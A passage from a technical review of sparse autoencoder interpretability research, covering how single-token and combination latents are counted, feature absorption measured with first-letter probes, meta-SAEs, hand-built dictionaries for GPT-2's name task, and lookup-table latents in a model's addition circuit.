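The figures for layer 0 alone are less reliable. Cho and colleagues give 0.50% for layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B and 0.47% for all its layers together. Both percentages should have the same denominator, so the figure for layer 0 should not be larger. The 0.50% matches the result of another rule they use, which compares each latent's decoder vector with the model's token embeddings. The decline from GPT-2 to Gemma at layer 0 therefore seems to mix two ways of counting.

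The embedding rule can never select more than about 1% of a layer's latents, because it requires a latent's match with its best token to stand out from its next-best match more than it does for 99% of the latents in that layer. In a comparison of eight SAEs for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, six had between 0.92% and 0.99% single-token latents. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the activation function makes little difference there, but those six SAEs were all close to the rule's maximum, so their percentages could hardly have differed.

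The choice of rule probably also explains much of the largest contrast in both papers, a roughly 46-fold difference between public dictionaries for Gemma and for Llama. Under the activation rule, the Llama dictionaries have almost no single-token latents. Cho and colleagues attribute this to converting the activation function after training, which changed how strongly the latents fire. With the embedding rule, they found 2,872 such latents for Llama 3.1 8B, and each one fired on its expected token at least once in a test sample.

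A more basic problem for combinations is that the rule ignores the surrounding text. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose has "the" at the top of its list, so it can count as a single-token latent. This may be why the count of single-token latents can rise with dictionary size even while latents are splitting. In GPT-2, the count rose from 0.8% to 1.48% of a layer's width as the dictionaries grew from 4 to 32 times the model's dimension.

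*Tokenized SAEs* (2025), which proposes giving the dictionary a separate lookup table for tokens, avoids this problem. It feeds every possible token into the model on its own, after a start-of-text marker, and records which latents fire strongly. In larger dictionaries, fewer tokens activated each latent, which shows that latents become more selective about tokens. But the test excludes latents that require a particular context, such as mathematical text, because they should stay off when a token appears alone.

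Common words rarely have a single-token latent. In layer 0 of GPT-2, the thousand most frequent tokens account for 5.7% of the single-token latents and 20.4% of the others. Latents for a word in particular contexts, like the hundred for "the", are most useful when the word is frequent, which may explain part of this. It can't be the whole explanation, because there should be little or no context to combine with in layer 0.

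A latent that fails the single-token test doesn't necessarily stand for a combination of features. Cho and colleagues call every latent that fails it "polysemantic", which would include a latent for French text or for citations.

### No general latent for "during"

Ameisen and colleagues found no latent that was active on all twelve of their "during" prompts, although one would expect a model to have a general feature for saying "during". Each of the more specific latents presumably combines the word with a particular kind of sentence that calls for it.

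Alternatively, the model itself may have no general feature for "during", only many separate features that can each raise the word's score. The dictionary would then be right not to have a general latent. The test covers only one word and twelve prompts, so it shows that a general latent can be missing but not how often.

Without a general latent, two prompts may involve the same step but have no node in common, which makes it hard to see that the step is the same. Ameisen and colleagues therefore group latents by hand into what they call supernodes. In the prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three latents are active on "Digital", each for the word in different cases and contexts. They treat the three as one unit because the abbreviation depends only on the word starting with D, and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes.

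Ameisen and colleagues group latents that fire in similar contexts, promote similar words or have similar edges, depending on the analysis. They tried to automate this by clustering decoder vectors or the connections in the graph, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. Some groups include latents with several meanings. For example, the supernode for Michael Jordan contains a latent that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on his name.

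A supernode restores the general feature by discarding whatever is specific to each latent. That works if the specific part doesn't affect the step. But if the model responds differently to "Digital" in different contexts, the grouping hides an interaction that might have been visible in the separate latents.

### What a latent's direction can be split into

Another approach is to look for the parts inside a latent. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that SAE latents are not a model's basic units, which would have to be unique, complete and indivisible.

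One test of completeness involved moving latents between SAEs of different sizes, using eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small and two for Gemma 2 2B. In a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 resembled no latent in an SAE with 768. Adding latents like these to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstruction because they supplied information it lacked. Adding latents that did have a close match usually made reconstruction worse because the SAE then represented the same information twice. Some of these resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once, as one would expect if the larger SAE had combined them. Larger SAEs therefore contain both new features and new combinations of features that smaller SAEs already represent.

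To look for parts directly, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder vectors of the first. It represents each of the 49,152 decoder vectors as a sum of a few "meta-latents", chosen from 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein splits into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The latent for rugby has parts for sports and for words starting with R. The latent for the Android operating system has parts for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

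Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five in 73% of 1,000 cases, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a smaller SAE trained on GPT-2 itself. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse.

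But we can't count combination latents this way. The type of meta-SAE used here fixes the average number of active parts in advance, at about four per latent, so most latents will have several parts whatever they stand for. The parts also explain only 55% of the variation in the decoder vectors.

A meta-SAE also learns from decoder vectors alone, so its results concern what a latent writes and not when it fires. Suppose that three latents all write the sum of two orthogonal directions, one for A and one for B. Their encoders could still differ as follows, with a and b equal to 1 when the features are present and 0 when they are absent:

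| Activation | A only | B only | A and B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √2 · ReLU(a + b − 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (a + b)/√2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0 |
| √2 · b | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |

Only the latent in the top row is a conjunction detector. The one in the middle row responds to either feature, and the one in the bottom row does not depend on A, like an absorbing latent. All three have the same decoder vector, so a meta-SAE would split them in the same way.

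The Einstein latent is probably closest to the bottom row. If it fired whenever a text mentioned a famous German scientist connected with astronomy, it would also fire on Johannes Kepler. It can fire only on Einstein by detecting his name. The other properties come with every mention of him, so one latent can write them all, much as the latent for "short" also writes "starts with S".

The method can also miss a real conjunction. If a latent writes only the interaction direction d_both, which need not resemble the directions for A and B, a meta-SAE might not detect either feature. Some of the unexplained 45% could be such directions, though a meta-SAE with too few parts would also leave a remainder.

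### Latents that turn off when an adjective is added

*Beyond a Bag of Features* examines which latents are active together. If every latent stood for a separate feature, the phrase "yellow shovel" would activate the latents for a shovel plus some for yellow. The test uses 200 sequences of phrases, each starting with a noun alone and adding as many as five adjectives, always in the sentence "This is a ...". It compares the latents active on the noun with and without the adjectives.

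Adding adjectives to a noun typically turned off between 20% and 60% of the latents that were active on the bare noun. The share that turned off grew with the number of adjectives and often with the depth of the layer. The main results come from a version of Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, and models with up to 27 billion parameters showed broadly similar trends.

In a toy model with 70 known features, by contrast, sufficiently wide SAEs did behave like a bag. When two features were present together, the active latents were nearly the same as those that each feature activated separately. The argument that spare latents go to combinations can still be true, because 70 features form 2,415 possible pairs, and if no pair is especially common, few of them would be worth a latent.

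Combination latents might explain the losses in real models. A latent for "shovel" might turn off because a latent for coloured tools activates instead. The paper considers feature absorption but finds it an incomplete explanation, because SAEs designed to reduce absorption showed similar losses. This is weaker evidence against combinations in general. Preventing a specific latent from absorbing a general one does not necessarily prevent latents for combinations of features that can each occur without the other, such as "yellow" and "shovel".

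The pre-activations don't rule out combinations either. Among the lost latents that had been active in earlier layers, about 80% had a pre-activation near zero on the noun, and few had a strongly negative one. The paper infers that their input had disappeared and that nothing was suppressing them. But the latent for "A without B" derived earlier has the encoder ReLU(a − b), so its pre-activation is also zero when both features are present at equal strength, even though the input from A is still there.

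A latent can also be lost for reasons other than a combination in the dictionary. Adding an adjective changes the noun's position and the word before it, so a latent for nouns that directly follow "a" should turn off. In the middle layers, around 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, so the model may have already used the information and stopped representing it. And some SAE designs always keep the same number of latents active, so any newly active latent must displace an old one.

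### Why these counts don't give a share

The same latent can fall into different categories depending on the rule. The table shows how the rules would probably classify two of the examples used so far:

| Rule | "The" in mathematical prose | "Short", which also writes "starts with S" |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing for tokens in context (Bricken and colleagues) | Combination | Single token |
| Top 20 activating tokens (Cho and colleagues) | Single token | Single token |
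| Each token on its own (*Tokenized SAEs*) | Does not fire | Single token |
| Splitting the decoder vector (Leask and colleagues) | Several parts | Several parts |

The results also use different denominators. The dictionary with over a hundred latents for "the" has more than 22,000 latents, so these make up about half a percent of it. But they could be involved in 5% of the text if "the" accounts for that share of tokens. The loss of 20% to 60% in *Beyond a Bag of Features* is a share of the latents active on one noun, not of the whole dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski's test of two-word phrases counted the phrases that have a latent, so it doesn't show how many latents stand for phrases.

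Absorption rates apply to an even narrower set of features, because researchers can measure absorption only when they know where the general latent should fire, as they do for a word's first letter. To estimate the overall share of latents that stand for combinations, researchers would need to test a random sample of latents, each on texts that contain its supposed features separately and together.

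## Intervention tests of absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues studied absorption in trained language models using the first letters of words. They identified words on which a letter's latent should have fired but didn't, then intervened on the model to find which latent had supplied the letter information instead.

### First letters as a test with known answers

Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that state the first letters of a few words and stop before the last answer. In one example, "tartan has the first letter: T" and "mirth has the first letter: M" are followed by "dog has the first letter:", which the model should complete with "D". Every word is a single token, so the model doesn't receive its individual letters and must have learned its spelling in training. The model does well on this task. Chanin and colleagues studied the activation vector at "dog",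 from which later attention heads retrieve the letter.

For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the entries of the activation vector. The weights define a direction in activation space, such as a direction for "starts with D". They trained the probes on 80% of the tokens and tested them on the other 20%. If a probe correctly classifies words by their first letter, the activation vector encodes that letter linearly, and a latent could in principle detect it too.

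Chanin and colleagues used dictionaries from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. These had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and a range of sparsity levels. For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder vector was closest to the probe's direction. There was usually one obvious candidate and sometimes a few, but these latents didn't classify words as well as the probes in any dictionary. In sparse dictionaries, they rarely fired on a wrong word but missed many right ones, and as density increased, they missed fewer but fired on more wrong words. On average, the best compromise was an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, but the best L0 differed between letters.

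A silent latent might not matter to the model, so they also measured what each latent contributes to the answer. They set the latent to zero at the word's token and recorded the change in

$$m = g_y - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g_l$$

where g is the logit of each capital letter and y is the correct one. The metric therefore compares the correct letter with the average of the other 25. They added the dictionary's reconstruction error back in, so that inserting the dictionary didn't itself change the model's output.

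### Which latent spells "short"

The best-documented case comes from a dictionary for layer 3 with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of S words it detects, is 0.81 out of 1. In a prompt with several S words, it fired on all of them except "short". The probe classifies "short" as an S word, and the model can spell it.

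Latent 1085 fired on "short" instead. It responds to variants of this one word, such as "short" and "SHORT". Its decoder vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the S direction:

| Latent | Cosine similarity with the S direction | Relative strength | Amount of the S direction added |
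|---|---|---|---|
| 6510, on a typical S word | about 0.6 | 1 | about 0.6 |
| 1085, on "short" | 0.12 | about 5 | about 0.6 |

Removing latent 1085 lowered the metric by more than 6, while the effect of every other latent was well below 0.5. This alone doesn't show that latent 1085 supplies the letter, because the model could instead have memorised that "short" starts with S. In that case, removing the word's identity would also remove the answer.

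Chanin and colleagues therefore split the latent's decoder vector into a part along the probe's direction and a part at right angles to it. When they removed the part along the probe's direction and repeated the ablation, the latent no longer had any significant effect. The decoder vector's cosine similarity with the probe is 0.12, so the removed part makes up only 1.4% of the vector's squared length. The model uses the same direction to get the first letter of "short" as it does for other S words, and almost everything else the latent writes is irrelevant to this task.

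For the "short" prompt, an attribution graph built from this dictionary would show a node for the word "short" leading to the answer "S", and no node for "starts with S", because that latent is inactive. The edge could have the right weight, since the "short" latent does supply the letter, but the node would be labeled with the word's identity even though its effect comes from spelling information. A reader would probably conclude that the model looks up the answer for this word. For most other S words, the graph would contain the general latent, so the same step would have different nodes on different prompts.

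A circuit covering all words that start with S would need the general S latent plus each word-specific latent that has absorbed the letter. Chanin and colleagues warn that such circuits may need far more latents than expected. Intervening on the general latent would also give uneven results across words. In another experiment, they turned off the latent for a word's real first letter and set the latent for a random new letter to its usual strength. With the best dictionaries, in layers 7 to 9, the model often output the new letter, but its answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption could explain some of the failures, because turning off a latent that is already inactive changes nothing.

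### From one word to an absorption rate

To count such cases across many words, Chanin and colleagues first allow for ordinary feature splitting. A pair of latents for lower-case and upper-case L should not count as absorption because only one of them fires at a time. They train a probe on the single most informative latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on, adding latents to the split as long as each one raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.

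They then collect the tokens on which all of these latents are silent but the original probe gives the right letter. For each token, they estimate the effect of ablating every latent with integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path and is faster than separate ablations. They count an absorption when the latent with the largest effect meets two conditions. Its cosine similarity with the probe must exceed 0.025, and its effect on the metric must be at least 1.0 larger than that of the runner-up. The absorption rate is

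$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorptions}}{\text{number of tokens the probe classifies correctly}}$$

If a letter has more than 200 missed tokens, they test a random sample of 200.

The absorption rate rises as dictionaries become wider and sparser. It shows no clear pattern across layers and varies widely between letters. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested. These included hundreds of public dictionaries and others they trained themselves for the first eight layers of two small models from other developers, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Some of the Llama dictionaries used the TopK design.

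Wider dictionaries had more absorption. This is evidence against one reader's suggestion that a dictionary with too few latents might have to merge some features, which would make absorption an understandable compromise instead of a defect. If too few latents were the cause, a larger dictionary should have less absorption. The increase fits the earlier derivation, in which the loss falls when the child's latent absorbs the parent feature, even if both features already have a latent. More latents also make room for rarer words, and the latent for each of these words can absorb a letter feature.

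### What the metric misses

Chanin and colleagues consider their rate an underestimate. It excludes cases where several latents share the absorption, because the rule requires one latent to have a clearly larger effect than the others. It also excludes partial absorption, where the letter's own latents still fire weakly, because the rule requires them not to fire at all.

The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. Around layer 18, attention moves information about the letter from the word's token to the last token of the prompt, where the model answers. After that, ablating a latent at the word's token has little effect, however much of the letter's direction the latent carries. Chanin and colleagues believe that absorption continues in later layers, but this test can't detect it there.

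The metric could also overcount absorption, though this risk is smaller. Gemma 2 2B's activation vectors have 2,304 entries, and two random directions with that many entries have a cosine similarity above 0.025 about one time in nine. A latent could therefore meet the similarity condition by chance, and it would also meet the ablation condition if the model had memorised the word's first letter. The metric doesn't include the test that settled the question for "short", which was to remove the probe's direction and ablate the rest. But most of the absorbing latents that Chanin and colleagues found had similarities between 0.05 and 0.15, which rarely occur by chance. They also report that the exact thresholds matter little, and that any ablation lead between 0.5 and 3.0 would have worked about as well.

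Later versions of the test replace the ablation with a measurement of how much of the probe's direction each latent writes. The share for one latent is

$$\frac{z_l\,(d_l \cdot p)}{x \cdot p}$$

where z_l is the latent's activation, d_l its decoder vector, p the probe's direction and x the model's activation vector. Chanin and colleagues suggest this themselves, and *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, adopts a version that also covers partial absorption and several absorbing latents. As *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) points out, measuring contributions directly makes results more consistent across layers. The cost is that a latent can write a direction that the model never reads, so the newer tests no longer establish that the absorbing latent affects the answer.

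*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the test to dictionaries for GPT-2 and extends it from letters to families of related concepts. It reports both full and fractional absorption. Full absorption requires the main latents to be inactive and another latent to supply at least 40% of the probe's direction. Fractional absorption measures how much other latents contribute when the main ones fall short. Some invented cases show why the choice of measure matters. The column for the original rule assumes that ablation effects are proportional to the shares.

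| Share from main latent | Shares from other latents | Original rule | Full absorption | Total share from other latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | Yes | Yes | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | No | Yes | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33 and 0.33 | No | No | 1.00 |
| 0.22 | 0.78 | No | No | 0.78 |

All four would give the source of the letter a wrong or incomplete label in a circuit graph. A low rate under either strict rule is therefore weak evidence that a graph attributes the letter to the correct source.

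### One latent for two letters

Absorbing latents are usually specific to one word, but there are exceptions. In an online discussion of the results, one of the researchers described a latent that fires on "assistance" and more weakly on "help", and that had absorbed both "starts with A" and "starts with H". Another fires on a group of words that share a prefix.

The latent for "assistance" and "help" is a stranger combination than the one for "short" because its words start with different letters. Its decoder has only one direction, so if that direction includes both letters, the latent writes some of "starts with A" on "help" and some of "starts with H" on "assistance". Unless something else cancels the wrong letter, the reconstruction is slightly wrong. This would barely change the metric, which compares the correct letter with the average of the 25 others, because the wrong letter is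 only one of those 25.

In a graph for "help", such a node might carry a label about assistance, since its strongest examples come from that word. The two words may share a latent because of their meanings, with the dictionary storing both of their first letters in it. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the model uses meaning to work out spelling, which a researcher could easily infer from the graph.

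### Searching for absorption without labels

All of these tests need a probe trained on labelled examples. Examples are easy to label for first letters but hard to label for something like deception, where it is often unclear which ones should count. One proposal is to find absorption automatically from the latents alone, by searching for pairs that have similar effects on later layers but never fire on the same token.

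To see why this might work, suppose a dictionary for a later layer has separate latents for "short" and "starts with S". Ablating the absorbing latent in the earlier dictionary changes both, because its decoder writes both features. Ablating the general latent, on a word where it is active, changes only "starts with S". Both earlier latents therefore affect "starts with S", even though sparsity keeps them from being active together. The same argument applies to features that combine freely, where the latents for "A without B" and "A and B" both affect anything downstream that depends on A.

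The method fails if the later dictionary has absorbed the same feature in the same way. One ablation would then affect the later dictionary's latent for "short" and the other would affect its latent for "starts with S", but no latent would respond to both.

The search didn't work well on Gemma 2 2B. The researchers described each latent by its effects on all the latents of a later dictionary, then compared these effects for pairs of latents that had not fired together in about a million prompts. The similarities formed one group, but they should have formed two if absorption were a distinct phenomenon by this measure. Pairs that looked like absorption appeared at both the high and low ends of the similarity scale. Some of the pairs with similar effects seemed unrelated, and others fired together once someone wrote a suitable prompt.

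Latents for two different tokens can also pass the test without any absorption. If "Barack" and "Obama" are separate tokens, their latents can never fire together, but they will have similar effects because they concern the same person. Ordinary splitting would pass too, since a latent for lower-case L and one for upper-case L share an effect and never fire together. Absorption should produce this pattern, but too many other things also produce it for the test to be reliable.

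### A dictionary built by hand

One can test a dictionary by building a better one for a single task and comparing the two, rather than by searching the original for errors. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) does this for a well-studied behaviour of GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model predicts "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already traced the attention heads responsible. Some heads detect the repeated name and where it first appeared. Others, called name movers, use this information to avoid the repeated name and copy the remaining one.

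Makelov and colleagues described each prompt by three attributes, which are the name to predict, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. They then approximated each activation in the relevant heads as a sum:

$$x \approx \bar{x} + u_{\text{answer}} + u_{\text{repeated}} + u_{\text{order}}$$

Here x̄ is the average activation over all prompts. The vector for "the answer is Mary", for example, is the average activation over prompts where the answer is Mary, minus x̄. The resulting dictionary has exactly three active units on every prompt and contains no conjunctions.

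Replacing the real activations with these sums preserved most of the model's performance. The sums also allowed precise edits. To change "Mary" to another name, Makelov and colleagues subtracted one vector and added another, then checked whether the model made the same prediction as when they inserted the activation from a prompt that contained the new name. The hand-built dictionary did well enough on these tests to serve as a standard for SAEs.

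Since a good dictionary might divide the task differently, Makelov and colleagues let an SAE remove and add up to two latents in total for each edit, chosen to bring the activation as close as possible to the target. This left a loophole for a dictionary with a latent for every combination of two names and an order, of which there are about 93,000 with 216 names. Such a dictionary could make any edit by swapping a single latent, but the swap would replace everything in the activation to change one attribute. They therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed, a test that a dictionary of combinations can fail even when its edits work.

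Standard ReLU SAEs were markedly worse for editing than the hand-built dictionary. Newer designs, especially TopK SAEs with three active latents, came close to it. But Makelov and colleagues had trained all of these on activations from the task's own prompts. Standard SAEs trained on ordinary web text did even worse at editing, and their reconstructions preserved less of the model's performance. The researchers also tested a small model of children's stories, using TopK SAEs trained on the model's general training data. Changing as many as eight latents didn't match the effect of the hand-built edits. Circuit work usually relies on dictionaries trained on general text, so the less favourable results are more relevant to it.

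### Names and positions that add up

This comparison also contains something close to a test for an interaction. Makelov and colleagues built a second dictionary with a separate vector for every pair of a name and a position, so that "Mary, first" and "Mary, second" could differ in any way at all. If name and position simply add, the four vectors for two names satisfy

$$u(\text{Mary},1) - u(\text{Mary},2) - u(\text{John},1) + u(\text{John},2) = 0$$

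and the extra freedom is useless. It nearly was. Averaged over each class of heads and type of activation, the dictionary of separate attributes explained between 91% and 100% of the variation in the reconstructions from the dictionary of pairs. For the name movers, the lowest figure was 96%.

The remaining few percent could still contain some interaction, which could matter because position may itself account for only a small part of the variation. Makelov and colleagues also checked whether moving a name from one position to the other changes its vector in the same direction as the separate order vectors do. The cosine similarity would be 1 for a perfectly additive code and typically about 1/8 for random directions. The averages were below 1 but clearly above chance.

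Yet the SAEs of Makelov and colleagues had latents for particular names in particular positions, as well as latents for positions, in the name movers' keys, the vectors that determine which tokens a head attends to. A latent that fires only on "Mary" as the first name detects a conjunction, even though the model's activations there are close to a plain sum of name and position. This is probably the closest these experiments come to showing a dictionary introduce a conjunction when applied to a trained language model. The evidence is only suggestive, because Makelov and colleagues chose each latent's label from a fixed list by its F1 score and describe this part of their analysis as exploratory.

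The model does combine features at the next step, where the attention score multiplies features in the current token's query by features in an earlier token's key. In one name mover head, only three kinds of query-key pair mattered much: the repeated name in the query with the same name in the key, the order in both, and the answer's name in both. Matching the names is an interaction between features, but it happens in the attention score and doesn't require a conjunction in the activations.

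The SAEs also made errors other than absorption. In the queries of the same head, they split the order of the names, which has only two values, into ten or more latents, each of which fired on a small set of prompts with no apparent theme. Absorption leaves a general latent with gaps, but here there was no general latent at all, and a graph would show an arbitrary fragment for each prompt. Training with other random starts and datasets produced similar fragments more often than expected by chance, so overfitting to one dataset doesn't fully explain them.

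Some features got hardly any latents. Those queries contain both the name to predict and the repeated name, and ablating either changes the difference between their logits by about 0.5. With a suitable penalty, the SAEs had a recognisable latent for more than 80% of the names to predict, but never for more than about 10% of the repeated names. The vectors for the names to predict are slightly longer, and when Makelov and colleagues subtracted part of them from the activations, latents for the repeated names began to appear. So a graph can lack a node for something the model uses because another feature at the same place is stronger.

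### Looking for the effect on whole circuits

If absorption is common, the circuits for different examples of one task should share fewer nodes, because a latent for "short", for instance, can only appear in the circuit for a prompt with that word. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this kind of overlap, but not absorption. For six tasks and five models, they built a circuit for each example from the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores, then kept the units that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits.

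These shared units typically made up 88.6% of the circuit for a single example when the units were attention heads and whole MLPs, but only 3.9% when they were individual neurons. However, the neuron circuits were much more specific to their task. Removing the shared neurons for one task damaged that task far more than removing those for another. Li and Subramani also mention preliminary evidence that circuits built from dictionary latents don't combine this specificity with a high proportion of shared units either.

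Absorption and splitting would produce low overlap between circuits, but low overlap isn't a reliable sign of them because neuron circuits show it too. Neurons are part of the original model, and no sparsity penalty has divided them into special cases. To attribute low overlap to absorption, researchers would have to compare circuits for the same prompts before and after returning the absorbed direction to the general latent.

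For first letters, such a correction is possible. Let p be the probe's direction, with length 1, and let d⊥ be what remains of the latent's decoder vector d after removing its part along p. The edge from the latent to a later target with encoder vector e is then a sum of two parts:

$$z\,(d \cdot e) = z\,(d \cdot p)(p \cdot e) + z\,(d_\perp \cdot e)$$

The first part belongs to "starts with S" and the second to the word "short". A researcher could draw them as two nodes, and the graph would then agree with the graphs for other S words. The total doesn't change, because the letter was already a separate, linear feature and the dictionary had only assigned it to the wrong latent.

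This repair would not work if a latent hid an interaction between features. Suppose each of two features raises an output by 1 when it occurs alone, but together they raise it by 4. The additional 2 belongs to neither feature, so dividing the latent's decoder vector between them could not account for it. The experiment on "short" gives no sign of such an effect in spelling, since removing everything but the letter's direction from the latent barely changed the answer. Absorption is therefore good evidence that latents can be misleading about where a feature is present, but much weaker evidence that they hide computations in which features interact.

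## Conjunction latents in a language model's addition circuit

Addition requires the model to combine features, unlike spelling, where the first letter had its own direction. The last digit of 36 + 59 depends on both the 6 and the 9, and knowing only one of them leaves every last digit equally likely. Addition is also small enough to examine completely, since two numbers between 0 and 99 give only 10,000 problems.

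### From 36 + 59 to 95

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". The model answers all 10,000 problems of this form correctly. They plotted each latent's response to all 10,000 problems, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. A latent that responds to only one of the numbers produces stripes, a latent for a particular sum produces a diagonal line, and a latent for a pair of last digits produces a grid of evenly spaced points.

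They sorted most of the latents into operand latents, which respond to one number, sum latents, which respond to the result, and lookup-table latents, which respond to particular combinations of the two numbers. The rules differ a good deal in how many of the 10,000 problems they cover:

| Kind of latent | Example | Problems covered |
|---|---|---|
| Operand | First number ends in 6 | 1,000 |
| Lookup table | First number ends in 6, second ends in 9 | 100 |
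| Sum | Sum ends in 5 | 1,000 |
| Sum | Sum ends in 95 | 100 |

For 36 + 59, the graph has three parallel paths. One computes the last digit. Operand latents for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" feed a lookup-table latent for that pair, which feeds a latent for "sum ends in 5". The other two paths estimate the size of the result at low and moderate precision, and lead to a latent for sums of about 92. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the paths together determine the answer. A latent for "sum ends in 95" combines them shortly before the output.

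The connections aren't specific to this prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also examined the fixed weights between latents and found that latents for a result ending in 5 receive input from the lookup latents for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and other pairs whose sum ends in 5. According to a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a companion paper about the same model, the 6 + 9 latent also fires when the model works out the year of a citation or fills in a spreadsheet. So it isn't tied to one kind of text, unlike a latent for "the" in mathematical prose.

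### Why one step can't detect a sum

The lookup latents are conjunction detectors. The sparsity penalty could have produced them, as it does for other pairs of features, but here there is also a reason unrelated to sparsity for the dictionary to combine the numbers.

Suppose that a latent receives separate contributions from the first number, a, and the second number, b. Its pre-activation is then

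$$h(a,b) = p(a) + q(b) + c$$

where p and q can be any functions and c is a constant. Take two problems, x + y and z + w, and swap their second numbers. The total stays the same:

$$h(x,y) + h(z,w) = h(x,w) + h(z,y)$$

If the latent fires on x + y and z + w, both terms on the left exceed its threshold. The terms on the right have the same total, so at least one of them must exceed the threshold too. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

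The constraint rules out a latent that detects a sum of 5 in a single step. Such a latent would have to fire on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so it would also fire on 1 + 3, which is 4, or on 2 + 4, which is 6. A latent for a single pair of digits avoids this problem because it doesn't have to fire on a second pair, but it can't ignore the order of the digits. If it fired on both 6 + 9 and 9 + 6, it would also have to fire on 6 + 6 or 9 + 9.

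The constraint assumes that attention and normalisation are the same in all four problems, and that no earlier layer has combined the numbers. It does not apply to later latents, which can take the outputs of earlier ones as input, and this is how the graph can contain latents for sums. Ameisen and colleagues argue that the constraint also applies to the model, because its neurons, like the latents, apply a nonlinear function to a sum of inputs. If so, both the model and the transcoder need an intermediate step, and a graph that went directly from the digits to a general sum latent would misrepresent both.

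This doesn't prove that the intermediate step has to be a lookup table. Let s be the sum of the two last digits. A latent can compute ReLU(s − k) in one step for any number k, because s is itself a sum of separate contributions. The next layer can then isolate a sum of exactly 5 with

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s-4) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-5) + \mathrm{ReLU}(s-6)$$

which is 1 when s is 5 and 0 when s is any other whole number. Eighteen such latents, with k from 0 to 17, are enough to distinguish every possible sum of two digits. A lookup table needs many more latents but uses them far more sparingly:

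| Intermediate step for two last digits | Latents needed | Active on 6 + 9 |
|---|---|---|
| One latent for each ordered pair of digits | 100 | 1 |
| One latent for each k in ReLU(s − k) | 18 | 15 |

The inputs to either version need only 20 operand latents, ten for each number. A dictionary with millions of latents easily has room for the 82 extra latents of a lookup table, and the sparsity penalty in its training loss is lower when one latent is active instead of 15. The architecture therefore explains why the dictionary has an intermediate step, and the sparsity penalty is a likely reason for the form of that step. The original model was not trained with that penalty, so its own intermediate step could be quite different.

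### Suppressing digits and pairs of digits

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by setting groups of latents to the negative of their usual activations and recording the model's answer:

| Suppressed latents | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| "Ends in 6" | 98 |
| "Ends in 9" | 91 |
| Lookup table for 6 + 9 | Spread over a range of about 5 |
| "Sum ends in 95" | Spread over a wider range |

Suppressing either digit turned off the whole last-digit path, including the lookup latents, but left the latents for a sum of about 92 mostly intact. Suppressing the low-precision operand latents did the opposite. This is good evidence that the model computes the last digit and the approximate size separately. The result for the lookup latents is also consistent with this, since without a last digit the model should still be able to estimate the size of the answer.

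The exact wrong answers are harder to interpret. An answer of 98 would make sense if the model had added 9 to itself, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. But by the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such patterns. Besides removing a digit, setting a latent to a negative value can push the activations towards another digit, with no guarantee of which one.

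None of these interventions shows that the model itself has a unit for the combination of 6 and 9. The lookup latent writes a direction that favours answers ending in 5, so cancelling that direction should make the model less certain of the last digit, however the model computed it.

The latents' labels would also have been wrong without the plots. When Ameisen and colleagues had only examples from ordinary text, they labeled the 6 + 9 lookup latent "sum ends in 5", because a number ending in 5 kept following it. Ten ordered pairs of digits have a sum ending in 5, so the label was ten times too broad. A graph with this label would seem to show a general sum latent that takes its input directly from the digits, which the constraint rules out.

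They also found latents that seemed to respond to only a few inputs, and they couldn't tell from the examples whether the latents were really that selective or those inputs were just common in the dataset. A reader of the same examples could therefore mistake a broader rule for a conjunction.

### Rules in single neurons

Researchers can check whether a model has its own conjunctions by looking at its neurons, which exist whether or not anyone trains a dictionary. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined neurons in four open models, mainly Meta's Llama 3 8B, and ranked them by how much each affected the answers to arithmetic problems. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to preserve most of the model's arithmetic performance.

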